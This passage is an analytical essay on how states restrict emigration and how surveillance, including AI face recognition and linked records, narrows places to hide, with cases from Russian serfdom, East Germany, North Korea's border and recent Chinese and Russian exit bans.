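Virginia's first elected assembly met in 1619, the same year a ship brought captive Africans to the colony. Its planters later came to depend on enslaved workers. Settlers had gained political rights because land was open and labour was scarce, but the same conditions also gave planters a reason to buy people who could not legally leave.

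The economist Evsey Domar explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) why a government that wants to support a landowning class has to stop peasants from taking free land or from leaving the estates. If a peasant can clear a free plot and produce 100 a year on it, he will not work for a landowner for less than 100, which leaves the landowner with nothing. Free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work therefore cannot all exist together, though any two of them can.

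Domar's main example is Russia. In the second half of the sixteenth century, its conquests opened up large areas to the south and east, and peasants moved there in great numbers. The tsar paid his cavalrymen with estates, which were worthless without anyone to farm them. Because the peasants had somewhere to go and the state badly needed them to stay, it gradually withdrew their right to move. The law code of 1649 bound them to their lords permanently and let the lords reclaim runaways however long they had been gone.

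This counts against the idea that a ruler's dependence on people protects them, but scarce labour did not always lead to serfdom. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of England's people in the fourteenth century, and parliament tried to hold down wages and keep workers in place. English serfdom nevertheless faded over the following generations. Domar saw that his theory could not explain this without politics. One likely reason is that each lord wanted other lords to return his runaways but was happy to hire theirs. Binding workers to the land requires a state that can make employers cooperate, as the Russian state eventually could.

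### East Germany closes the door

East Germany, which had a modern workforce, faced a similar problem. At least three million people moved from east to west between the end of the Second World War and 1961. The state lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany in its first years, according to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of East German emigration policy. Most were young and well educated. The government made emigration illegal in 1952 and fortified the border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In August 1961 it built the Wall around West Berlin, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year.

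Better conditions elsewhere could make the coercion worse. PoliSciData's *Why Did East Germany Deter Emigration Through Imprisonment?*, a summary of research, reports that the authorities jailed more people for trying to leave when West Germany's economic prospects improved. In the exit game, a better life outside gives the citizen more bargaining power. In East Germany, it also made the government more anxious to stop her, which it had the means to do.

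### Letting the critics go

East Germany did not want to keep pensioners, who cost it money, or dissidents, who caused trouble. Anyone who wanted to leave legally had to apply for an exit visa, and officials usually refused the first application to see how determined the applicant was. Applicants could lose their jobs or university places, and their relatives could suffer too. In response, many made themselves a nuisance by staying away from elections, tying white ribbons to their car aerials or repeatedly breaking the law.

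This ordeal helped the government identify people who disliked the regime but kept quiet about it, which even the Stasi, its enormous secret police, had trouble doing. People revealed their dislike by applying for a visa and persisting under pressure. In *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) examined more than 500 randomly chosen application files and found that the authorities were significantly more likely to let applicants leave if they had actively opposed the regime.

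Political scientists call this use of emigration a safety valve. It relieves pressure on the ruler because the people who leave are those most likely to organise others. Cuba is the best-known example outside the Soviet bloc. In 1980 Fidel Castro's government let about 125,000 people leave by boat from the port of Mariel, including some it had taken from its prisons. In August 1994, after a rare riot on the Havana seafront, it began letting people leave on rafts, and more than 30,000 went within weeks. Castro clearly preferred angry people to leave the country, and he stayed in power both times, though he might have done so anyway.

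In 1984 the East German government let many more people emigrate, and officials hoped this would rid them of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles". The government also needed foreign credit, and West Germany had offered it two loans of a billion marks each on condition that it eased travel and emigration, among other things. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, was pressing it too. In September 1983 the government gave people with relatives abroad a legal basis for applying to leave. New applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and over the next two years about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

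*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* compares crime in counties that lost many people in 1984 with crime in counties that lost few. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, which suggests the government got rid of some of the people it wanted to lose. But attempts to cross the border illegally rose by more than 200 per cent. Each person who left gave friends and relatives a contact in the West, and neighbours learned that defying the authorities could earn a visa. Officials complained in an internal government report that every exit they allowed "generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants".

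The comparison is confounded because the government chose who could leave, and because the later years include 1989, when people across the country were trying to get out. But the complaint in the government's own report makes the explanation more believable. Letting some people leave seems to have relieved the pressure for a while and then increased it.

### Flight and protest in 1989

When Hungary opened its border in 1989, the East German government could no longer choose who left. Tens of thousands fled, and crowds in Leipzig began to gather every Monday. In a review of research on the protesters, Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations between 25 September and 18 December. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Wall opened.

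East Germans who wanted to leave were often at odds with those who wanted reform. The first group chanted "we want out", and the second answered "we're staying here". Hirschman records in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that Leipzig activists later told him the second slogan could also mean "you won't get rid of us". That was a threat to a government that had spent years sending its critics abroad.

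Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass flight gave isolated people a shared occasion and reason to protest, and showed them that others were unhappy too. Pfaff and Kim (2003) compared East German counties and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell as emigration went higher. Emigration gives a town something to protest about, but when too many people leave, the friends and colleagues who would have marched together are gone.

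East Germans also had an unusually good alternative for people living under a dictatorship. West Germany was richer and democratic, shared their language and treated them as citizens. Exit did not make the East German leaders govern better in the sense Montesquieu had in mind. They lost power within months, and their state disappeared the next year.

The effect of emigration may depend more generally on where people go. Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, studied autocracies over half a century. Because governments control how many people actually leave, Miller and Peters used factors such as geography to estimate how many would be expected to leave and where they would go. Autocracies whose citizens would tend to go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Autocracies from which many people were expected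 to leave for economic reasons lasted longer and restricted emigration less. Money that emigrants send home can ease discontent, though their news of free elections may increase it.

### What decides the ruler's response?

In the earlier example, the ruler could take 30 from a subject while the border was open, and 80 once he had raised her cost of leaving by 50. He would therefore pay up to 50 per subject for a barrier, or up to 50 million if he had a million such subjects. A tax cut has to reach everyone who might leave, while a wall costs about the same whether it holds in one million people or five. Coercion is therefore most tempting when a large part of the population wants to leave and there are few ways out.

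Concessions become the better choice for a ruler when he cannot stop people from leaving, or when stopping them would mean giving up something else he wants. Burmese kings could not have closed off the hills. East Germany could close its border, but by 1983 keeping it closed was hurting its access to credit. Concessions also cost less when the ruler has to persuade only a few people to stay, such as engineers, and can pay them without paying everyone.

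A ruler benefits from letting people leave when they cost him more than they bring in. If a subject pays 30 in tax but might organise protests that cost the ruler 100, the ruler could be 70 better off if that subject emigrates. This is true of many more people when the ruler lives on oil and needs little from his subjects.

It is harder to say why Sweden never closed its ports. Most of its county governors told the central government in 1882 that emigration was bad for the country, and proposals to restrict it kept coming up in parliament. Perhaps the landowners could not agree, or the restrictions looked too difficult to enforce. Swedish workers, unlike Russian serfs and East Germans, could also organise and use the possibility of leaving to press their demands. Stockholm unions ran English classes and helped colleagues emigrate, and the Social Democrats' main newspaper reported on American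 jobs. People who stayed seem to have gained most from the ability to leave when they were also free enough to bargain with it.

East Germany kept its young workers in and let pensioners and dissidents leave, all under the same laws. It could do this only to the extent that it could tell these groups apart, and it had to wait for quiet opponents to apply to leave before it could identify them. Michel, Miller and Peters suggest that East Germany may be the best historical parallel to autocracies that now use digital surveillance, because it gathered so much data for its time. A government that could identify a discontented engineer before she applied to leave could give her a raise or take away her passport without changing her neighbours' taxes.

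## How has surveillance reduced the places to hide?

To catch someone in hiding, a government has to detect that somebody is there, identify the person, locate them and then reach them before they move on. The Karen villagers who fled into the Burmese hills made all of this harder by living in tiny groups far from any road.

To catch someone, the government must succeed at all four steps, so their success rates multiply. If each step works half the time, the government catches about 6 per cent of the people it seeks. If AI raises the first three to 90 per cent and leaves the last unchanged, it catches about 36 per cent. Even if the first three steps always worked, it would catch only half until its officers got better at reaching people.

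In a city, people are everywhere, so the hardest step in finding someone is picking out one face among thousands. On a closed border, anyone is a suspect, so a guard only has to notice movement.

### Who watches the cameras?

China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*. If one guard could watch twenty screens, watching every camera around the clock in three shifts would take 90 million guards. Without enough people or software to watch them, cameras mostly help after an event, when an investigator already knows which recording to look for.

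Older police states, which relied on paper and tape, were also limited by how much material their staff could process. Someone had to spend an hour listening to each hour of tapped conversation, and a clerk then had to file the result where a colleague could find it. Even the Stasi struggled to spot East Germany's quiet opponents. The Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) cites estimates that as many as 1 in 20 North Koreans, or about 1.3 million people, help to watch the others, but suggests that the state may still be unable to use all the data it can collect.

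Software removes much of the work of finding people in a crowd. On 29 December 2025, police in the centre of Manchester ran live face recognition for just under four and a half hours. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 34,400 faces seen and a watchlist of 8,684 people. Checking every face against every entry takes about 300 million comparisons. The system raised 11 alerts, so officers had to consider 11 people instead of 34,400, and they made three arrests.

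### Faces in a city

Face recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers and compares it with the string for each face on a watchlist. If two strings are similar enough, the software alerts an officer. The police choose how similar they must be. A stricter threshold means fewer false alerts, but more wanted people walk past unnoticed.

False alerts are rare in British use. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 in a year when more than three million faces passed the London force's cameras. That figure doesn't measure how many people the cameras missed, which can be counted only if someone knows who was in the crowd.

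University of Cambridge researchers sent recruits past live facial recognition cameras during a real Essex Police deployment. The system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found a recognition rate of 89 per cent, with false matches for 0.017 per cent of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Both studies found that conditions around the cameras affected the results, as Essex Police (2026) acknowledge.

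Even the lower rate would make it hard for someone to hide in a city for long. If every camera had an independent 50.7 per cent chance of recognising her, she would get past four of them about 6 per cent of the time, and past ten less than once in a thousand tries. The chances are not independent, since a hood that hides her face from one camera may hide it from the next, but she would have to keep her face hidden every time she went out.

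False alerts become a bigger problem as governments scan more people. A city that scanned ten million faces a day would get 1,700 false alerts daily at the laboratory's rate, or 40 at the Metropolitan Police's rate. A longer watchlist also makes each passer-by more likely to resemble someone on it. The mistakes may fall more heavily on Black people. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people whom the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the sample was.

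Results from live facial recognition vary widely by place. In the London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces for £320,000, or about 64 pence each, and led directly to no arrests and one false match. The rail trial's figures don't show whether the system missed wanted people or none passed the cameras. British police also put up signs where they use the cameras, so a wanted person who reads them can turn back.

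A government hunting its critics could use the same cameras with a different watchlist, and would be unlikely to put up signs warning people about them. In Britain, according to Statewatch (2026), these lists usually consist of custody photographs of wanted people. But in May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live face recognition at a protest for the first time.

### Records that join up

A government can identify a person on camera only if it already holds a picture of her. The footage becomes much more useful when one identity number links that picture to her bank account, train ticket and phone contract, because software can then combine the records into a history of where she went and what she bought.

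Schneier on Security describes the case of Lao Duan in China, who lost his job, could not repay his loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major junction, and a large electronic billboard showed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

Having no official record used to help people hide, as it did in the hills of Southeast Asia, but it now attracts attention in a country that has registered nearly everyone else. China's government database holds the faces of almost all residents but not of North Koreans who secretly crossed the border, so they stand out when a camera finds no match, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s facial recognition technology hinders North Korean escapees*. During the pandemic, North Korean women in China without official identification could not use public transport or get medical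 care, according to the UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025).

Linked records fail to track people who can avoid being recorded, for example by paying in cash or by getting a lift from a friend instead of buying a ticket. Shin Ju-ye, a North Korean who had lived in China since the 1990s, told Reuters that during the pandemic village officials ordered North Koreans to register their biometric data. She refused, travelled to the Vietnamese border in private vehicles and reached South Korea in 2023. *‘Fishing net’* (Park and Baptista, 2024) reports her story, along with a missionary's estimate that more than 90 per cent of North Koreans now in China have registered with the police.

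Gaps in surveillance shrink as cash disappears, and phone payments are spreading in Pyongyang. Renewing a North Korean identity card now also requires fingerprints and a photograph. The Stimson Center expects digital fingerprints to make fake cards difficult or impossible to use.

### Phones

A mobile phone constantly signals nearby masts so that the network can deliver calls, and the operator therefore knows roughly where the phone is. The estimate is fairly good in a city, where masts are close together, but much worse in the countryside, where one mast may cover a whole valley. Satellite positioning is more precise, but to use it the police need access to the phone or to an app that records its position.

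Police can also use an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identifying numbers. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* lists these among the tools that governments now use on migrants, along with GPS tags and equipment for copying the contents of a phone. Britain fitted GPS tags to some people who arrived in small boats, and its data protection authority found this unlawful.

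Changing phones may not prevent tracking. If the new phone is at the same addresses by night and by day as the old one was, software can match the two, even if the owner bought the new one under a false name.

Leaving the phone behind works better, because the system locates only the device, and its owner may be elsewhere. But someone who flees without a phone cannot call a smuggler or pay through an app, and a phone that goes silent on the day its owner vanishes is a clue. In North Korea, OHCHR cites an estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of the population had a mobile phone by 2022, with coverage almost everywhere.

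### The view from above

Drones and satellites extend surveillance to places without masts or street cameras. A thermal camera on a drone detects body heat against cooler ground, which works well on a cold night in open country. It works badly over hot ground or thick forest, and a small drone must return often for a new battery.

Satellites cover far more land but show people poorly. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel is roughly 30 centimetres across, so a person is only a pixel or two. Roofs, tracks, vehicles and cleared fields show up much better. Software that compares images from different dates can point an analyst to a clearing that was not there last month. Such software would have seriously threatened the shifting cultivators of Zomia.

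Terrain and tree cover also limit researchers who watch governments. When Human Rights Watch counted guard posts on North Korea's border from satellite images, it left out some rugged or heavily wooded areas because the images were harder to interpret. People can still hide in hills and forests, but villages and fields there are easier to find than they once were.

### North Korea's northern border

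The usual escape route from North Korea crosses a river into China and continues through Southeast Asia to South Korea. In a 2024 report, Human Rights Watch compared images of 321 kilometres of the northern border, about a quarter of the total, from 2019 with images from 2022 and 2023. The government had built 482 kilometres of new fencing there, much of it in a second line behind the first. The number of guard posts, small huts for one or two guards, had increased from 38 to 6,506.

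From August 2020, guards also had orders to shoot anyone who entered a zone one to two kilometres deep along the border without permission. The government reportedly sent more than 2,000 special forces soldiers to help enforce the orders and to stop border guards from taking bribes. Journalists with contacts in the country reported that soldiers had killed 14 people by July 2022.

The table lists these changes alongside the number of North Korean defectors arriving in South Korea. The arrival figures come from the Ministry of Unification in Seoul, with later years from Song's *Fewer North Korean defectors arrived in Seoul last year* (2026) and AFP's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026).

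| Year | Arrivals | Changes along the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,137 | North Korea reportedly orders cameras for the whole border with China |
| 2019 | 1,047 | A local source reports that the cameras are in place |
| 2020 | 229 | North Korea closes its borders in January and issues the order to shoot in August |
| 2021 | 63 | Kim Jong Un reportedly orders walls and fences along the whole northern border |
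| 2022 | 67 | Fence building continues |
| 2023 | 196 | North Korea partly reopens; China steps up surveillance on its side |
| 2024 | 236 | China sets quotas for border police in Jilin province |
| 2025 | 224 | A local source reports AI motion alarms along the whole border |
| 2026, first half | 63 | Arrivals are down by more than a third on a year earlier |

### Fences, guards or cameras?

The fences cannot explain most of the initial fall. Arrivals dropped by 78 per cent in 2020, before Kim reportedly ordered barriers along the whole border. Pandemic controls in China and other countries on the route were also stopping people who had already left North Korea.

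Arrivals in South Korea are a delayed measure of escapes from North Korea, because most people spend several years abroad first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *38 North Korean Defectors Entered in Q1 This Year* (2025). The rise in 2024 came from people who had been stuck in countries such as China during the pandemic, so it does not show that people were getting past the new fences. The fall in 2026 could mean that fewer people are left in those countries to make the rest of the journey.

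Fences alone had not kept people in. In 2019, they already ran along 72 per cent of the stretch that Human Rights Watch studied, and more than a thousand people still reached South Korea that year. A former trader remembered border fences so weak she could have pushed them over. A former soldier said that his unit was told to build a cement wall but had no cement, so the men stood up tree trunks and painted them with watered-down cement. The barrier became much more dangerous once guards stood along it with orders to shoot and reason to fear taking a bribe.

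Keeping one guard day and night in each of the 6,506 posts along a quarter of the border would take about 19,500 guards, working in three shifts. Automatic alarms could reduce this kind of work.

There is only thin evidence that AI has already reduced the places to hide. A source told Daily NK, a news service with informants in North Korea, that cameras covered the length of both border rivers by February, apparently in 2019, before the new fences went up. ASIAPRESS (2025) has reported newer cameras at the border city of Hyesan since 2024. NK Insider's *North Korea and China introduce AI-based surveillance at border* describes a system that detects movement and alerts military command centres in both countries, which North Korea supposedly finished installing in April 2025. That report rests on a single anonymous source, and arrivals of defectors in South Korea had collapsed five years earlier.

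AI has probably mattered more on the Chinese side. Park and Baptista found government documents describing hundreds of face recognition cameras near the border, new deportation centres and extra patrol boats. The Transitional Justice Working Group, a Seoul group that monitors deportations, told them that Chinese police had caught about 70 per cent of those who tried to reach South Korea over the previous two years, up from about 20 per cent before.

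If those estimates are right, 30 people in every hundred now get through instead of 80. That change alone would have cut arrivals from 1,047 in 2019 to about 390. But 224 people arrived in 2025, so fewer must also have set out, whether because of the fences, the guards or fear of capture. This calculation is rough, and the arrests it attributes to surveillance may have come from police quotas, patrols or informers.

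The higher risk of capture also affects people who never try to leave, because their ruler can demand more of them before they would go. In the first section's example, where a subject who is caught loses 100, a rise in the risk from 20 to 70 per cent would let the ruler take 50 more. Smugglers' fees have also risen, reaching $10,000 to $15,000, according to Salvi in *Beijing using facial recognition to track down North Korean refugees*.

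### Gates in the fence

Some people still escape. Gyuri Kang left North Korea by boat in 2023 with her mother and aunt, AFP reports.

Large loads of goods also cross the fortified border. Satellite images show 43 makeshift river crossings in one northern province, most built in 2025, according to AccessDPRK's *Sino-DPRK Smuggling Sites Suggest Kim's Approval* (2026). Smugglers can drive vehicles across 37 of them and use barges at the other six. At least 20 lead to fence gates that border guards use for their patrols. In July 2025, 164 cars were parked in a small town nearby.

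Officials are unlikely to have missed so many crossings. AccessDPRK thinks Kim probably approved them, because the country needs the goods and the state can earn money from the cars. The crossings are therefore weak evidence about whether the cameras work. AccessDPRK also warns that they could give people with money and connections dozens of new ways out. Arrivals in South Korea have not risen since, though any such escapes may take years to show up.

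### Which gaps can AI close?

Human inattention is the easiest gap in surveillance to close. NK Insider's source said that a duty officer who fell asleep in front of the old camera screens would never know what he had missed, whereas the new system sounds an alarm. Software can also search records faster than any team of clerks and flag a face that has no record.

Surveillance has made it harder to escape by bribing guards. North Korea has begun to use it on its own security forces, and the Stimson Center points out that a camera cannot take a bribe. A guard who lets a family through in front of a camera risks leaving evidence for his superiors. But the officer who receives the recording can still be bribed, and cameras make no difference to crossings that the leadership wants open because it profits from them.

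AI does little to extend surveillance to places without electricity. North Koreans from rural areas described months without power, and the Stimson Center thinks networked cameras are unlikely to be used routinely in many of those areas in the short term. Where data are poor, AI can both help and harm. Software can sometimes match a misspelt name or a blurred photograph to the right person, but it can also link the wrong person to a crime more quickly than a clerk would.

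Catching the people that surveillance finds still takes officers or soldiers. In Croydon, police had to be on the street to stop whoever the cameras picked out. A government can do this easily for a few dissidents, but it would struggle if hundreds of thousands of people tried to leave at once. In remote country, a drone might find a family in an hour, but if the nearest patrol is two days' walk away, the family may have moved on by the time the patrol arrives. A government willing to kill people who flee could arm the drone instead of sending a patrol.

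## Can people still leave a state that wants to hold them?

Most emigrants leave openly, through an airport or a border post, so a government that wants to keep them can stop them at passport control without searching for them. An engineer who wants to move abroad needs travel papers, permission to depart, a country that will admit her and safety once she is there. The government can hold her by blocking any one of these.

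### Papers

A government can stop someone from leaving just by withholding her passport. An earlier Freedom House report, summarised in *Travel restrictions on critics*, found that at least 55 governments restricted the movement of their perceived opponents by revoking citizenship, confiscating passports, imposing travel bans or denying consular services.

Governments can also use some of these measures against people who have already left. Belarus refuses to renew the passports of dissidents abroad, and Nicaragua has made critics stateless by revoking their citizenship (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi 2026, *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent*). An exile whose passport expires may be unable to travel or renew her residence permit, and she may only be able to get a new passport in the country she fled.

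### China's new exit rules

China's cabinet, the State Council, approved new exit and entry rules on 29 June 2026, published them on 31 July and put them into effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for an exit ban (an official order that stops a named person from leaving).

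| Ground for banning a citizen from leaving | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| She served a term of police detention for obtaining travel papers by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| She broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | A national ministry, or her home province's government after an embassy or similar body has checked the facts | Six months to three years after she returns |
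| She broke export-control, technology-transfer or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national department | No limit stated |

None of these grounds requires a criminal conviction. HRIC, a group that monitors human rights in China, points out that embassies and provincial governments can end up judging what a person did abroad (2026). The third ground is the broadest, because the harm only has to be possible and the ban has no set end.

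The authority that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing what she did, which rule it relied on and how she can challenge the decision. It can skip this if telling her might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In that case, immigration officers tell her only what the authority's notice allows. Someone accused of endangering technological security could therefore discover the ban at the airport and never learn the reason, which would make the ban very hard to appeal.

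A separate article requires travellers to give true reasons for their applications. Officials can ask for electronic data to check those reasons, and can refuse travel papers or departure to anyone who lies. An engineer who plans to emigrate but says she is going on holiday could therefore be stopped from leaving. The lawyers Song and Guan consider these electronic checks one of the most substantive changes, because officials can compare passport use, travel history and household registration across databases.

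Song and Guan also stress that China's existing exit law already allowed bans, and that the new rules do not make ordinary citizens ask permission to travel. They add that nobody may be stopped merely because of their job or employer. China's internet regulator has also said that the measures do not target people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

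That limit may not help an AI engineer much, because she carries controlled knowledge in her head. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether conversations or remote access to computers could count as transferring technology abroad. They also advise companies to be especially careful when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. If describing her work to a foreign employer breaks the rules, taking a job with one could give the government a reason to stop her from leaving.

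*China's new decree imposing exit restrictions on nationals, foreigners sparks concern* (IANS, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch calls the grounds for the restrictions "ill-defined". It also notes that in July 2025, before the new rules, China stopped an American government employee and a Wells Fargo banker from leaving, though it charged neither with a crime. The rules are too new for anyone to know how often officials will use them.

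### Keeping AI researchers at home

China was already restricting AI researchers' travel before the new rules took effect. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the controls had begun at DeepSeek and that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. China had long held the passports of academics and state-company executives, but Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) describes the focus on AI and the extension to private companies as new.

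Chinese officials choose whom to restrict by the importance of their work, not by seniority alone, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission for even a short trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A researcher who gets permission to attend a conference abroad is probably more likely to come back if her children are still in China.

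These reports rely on anonymous sources and do not include the number of people the controls cover. A more specific case is Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and in April China demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Nusca reports that China also blocked the company's co-founders from leaving. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese organisation that works on export controls, concludes that the September rules give such exit bans a clear legal basis.

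A researcher may find it harder to leave when her employer keeps her passport than when she is under a formal ban. The duty to give written reasons applies when an authority formally decides to stop someone from leaving. If her employer keeps her passport, or an approval never arrives, she may have no decision to challenge.

Top AI researchers should have unusually strong exit options, because a rival programme would hire them and their own would suffer without them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. China could try to match such offers, but keeping its researchers' passports would cost it almost nothing. The government has good reason to restrict the people it most needs, as the tsars did when they bound scarce peasants to the land.

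Restrictions can also discourage researchers who are still abroad from returning. Suppose a scientist values her life overseas at 90 a year and a job at home at 100, but there is a one-in-four chance that the job turns out badly and is worth only 50. If she can leave again, she goes back to 90 in the bad case, so returning is worth 97.5 on average and she takes the job. If she can't leave, returning is worth only 87.5 on average and she stays abroad. Walsh said China had done well at attracting AI talent back, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys". Young researchers in China have a similar reason to emigrate before their work becomes important enough for anyone to stop them. Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China, whom Nusca quotes, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

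### Russia's automatic travel bans

China's formal exit bans require an authority to decide that a particular person should stay, but Russia has built a system that can stop a man from leaving without a separate decision about his travel. Under an April 2023 law, Russia enters draft summonses in an electronic register linked to border control. The register is designed to combine each man's addresses, job, education, health, taxes, property and court history, according to *Electronic military register*, a briefing from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

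A man may not leave Russia from the day his conscription summons enters the register. The law treats the summons as delivered seven days later, whether or not he has read it, as described in EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, so the ban can begin before he has officially received it. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date in the summons, he also faces bans on driving, borrowing money and registering property or a business. According to ThePrint's factbox from when the law passed, the travel ban on a man who fails to appear lasts until he reports to an enlistment office.

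The system started in three regions in November 2024. In May 2025 an organisation that helps deserters said the system had launched nationwide, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). Enforcement was still patchy for months afterwards. That September, border guards reportedly stopped a 28-year-old who had received a draft notice a few days earlier, according to iStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025). A group supporting conscientious objectors doubted the case was genuine, because his documents did not name the enlistment office behind the ban. A researcher told the EU agency that in 2024 and 2025 some men with summonses had flown out because border control had no record of them.

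The other penalties took effect more slowly. At the end of 2025, a man who had received a notice of restrictions could still take out loans, and a lawyer said that nobody had written the rules for applying these bans, according to Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). Enforcement of the travel ban has gone further. Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* reports, citing The Moscow Times, that men who had missed appointments began to receive automatic exit bans in March 2026. A decree the same month required every draft notice to appear both in the register and in the man's online account, according to the law firm Mosgolaw.

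So Russia's travel ban is in use, but it works only if the summons shows up on the border guard's screen. These reports give no figure for how many men it has stopped. Once the databases connect reliably, stopping another man takes almost no extra work. Unlike the Berlin Wall, the register can also stop the men the army wants and let everyone else travel. It also catches men when they return, because the border service automatically notifies an enlistment office.

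### Bans on critics

Governments also use travel bans against people whose work they do not need. Zawahir and colleagues, three students at the University of Essex, investigated such bans for the magazine Index on Censorship and published their findings on 31 July 2026. The university's project plan, *Investigating the Weaponisation of Travel Bans to Silence Dissent*, covered bans on both entering and leaving a country. It called for interviews, legal analysis and a search for politically suspect cases from the previous five years.

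The students found governments using travel bans around elections, protests and crackdowns, usually citing national security or public order. Saudi Arabia imprisoned Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds University, for tweets supporting women's rights. On her release it banned her from travelling for eight years, so she could not return to Britain to finish her studies. In Algeria, security agencies issue bans without a court's approval, and their targets have no clear way to appeal. The journalist Mustapha Bendjama told the students that his ban was a "mental imprisonment" and that he had lost his sources. India stopped the photojournalist Sanna Irshad Mattoo from flying to New York to collect a Pulitzer Prize.

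A ban helps a government in these cases by keeping critics away from foreign audiences and allies. East Germany often let its dissidents go because they caused trouble at home, but an exile today can still reach readers at home through the internet. Schenkkan (2025) argues in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* that digital communication has thus made emigrants matter more in their home countries' politics. A modern ruler may therefore gain less by sending critics abroad.

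The study uses cases chosen because they looked political, so it shows how bans work but not how common they are. Zawahir and colleagues describe the bans as part of a "coordinated assault" on human rights. Similar methods in several countries are weak evidence of coordination, since governments can copy one another or adopt the same methods independently.

### Who will let them in?

International law recognises a right to leave any country, but other countries have no general duty to let people in. An engineer whose government lets her leave still needs a visa for most destinations, and an airline will usually refuse to board her without one. Refugees have stronger legal protection, but they generally have to reach a country before they can ask it for asylum, and visa rules can prevent them from getting there.

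Some governments have made asylum harder to get even for people who arrive. Since 2024 the United States has partly suspended asylum claims at its southern border and detained and deported more people, according to *Collaboration and Resistance*, Freedom House's latest report on governments that pursue critics abroad (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026). In 2025 the United States deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. American officials also sent dozens of asylum-seekers back to Iran that year, including Christian converts and people who had taken part in protests. According to a legal aid group, the officials let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees before the deportations to persuade them to return.

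Money and skill can give people ways to leave that others don't have. Technology companies can sponsor the engineers they hire, and some governments give residence or citizenship to foreigners who invest enough. China is making the investment route riskier for its own citizens. It does not recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan advise anyone who holds a "backup passport" from a country where they have no real residence to give it up.

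Exit restrains a ruler less when other countries admit only some of his subjects. Suppose four subjects each produce 100 and would each keep 70 after moving abroad, and the ruler has to take the same amount from everyone. If all four could get visas, he could take no more than 30 from each, or 120 in total. If only one could get a visa, he could take 100 from each of the other three and collect 300 after she left, so her visa would not protect them. If he could identify her and stop her at the airport, he could take all 400.

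In practice, people can leave a state only if it lets them go and another country admits them. The people other countries are most willing to admit, such as AI researchers, are often the ones their own government most wants to keep. Pensioners and unskilled workers may be free to go but have no country that will take them.

Refugees may not reach safety even when another country has offered to take them. Forty Uyghur men who had fled repression in China spent more than a decade in immigration detention in Thailand. Other countries offered to resettle them, but Thailand deported them to China in February 2025. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportation helped the country avoid retaliation from China.

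### Safety after arrival

A government can still target people after they leave, a practice known as transnational repression. Freedom House has recorded 1,375 physical incidents by at least 54 governments since 2014, including killings, assaults, kidnappings and unlawful deportations. It recorded 126 of these in 2025.

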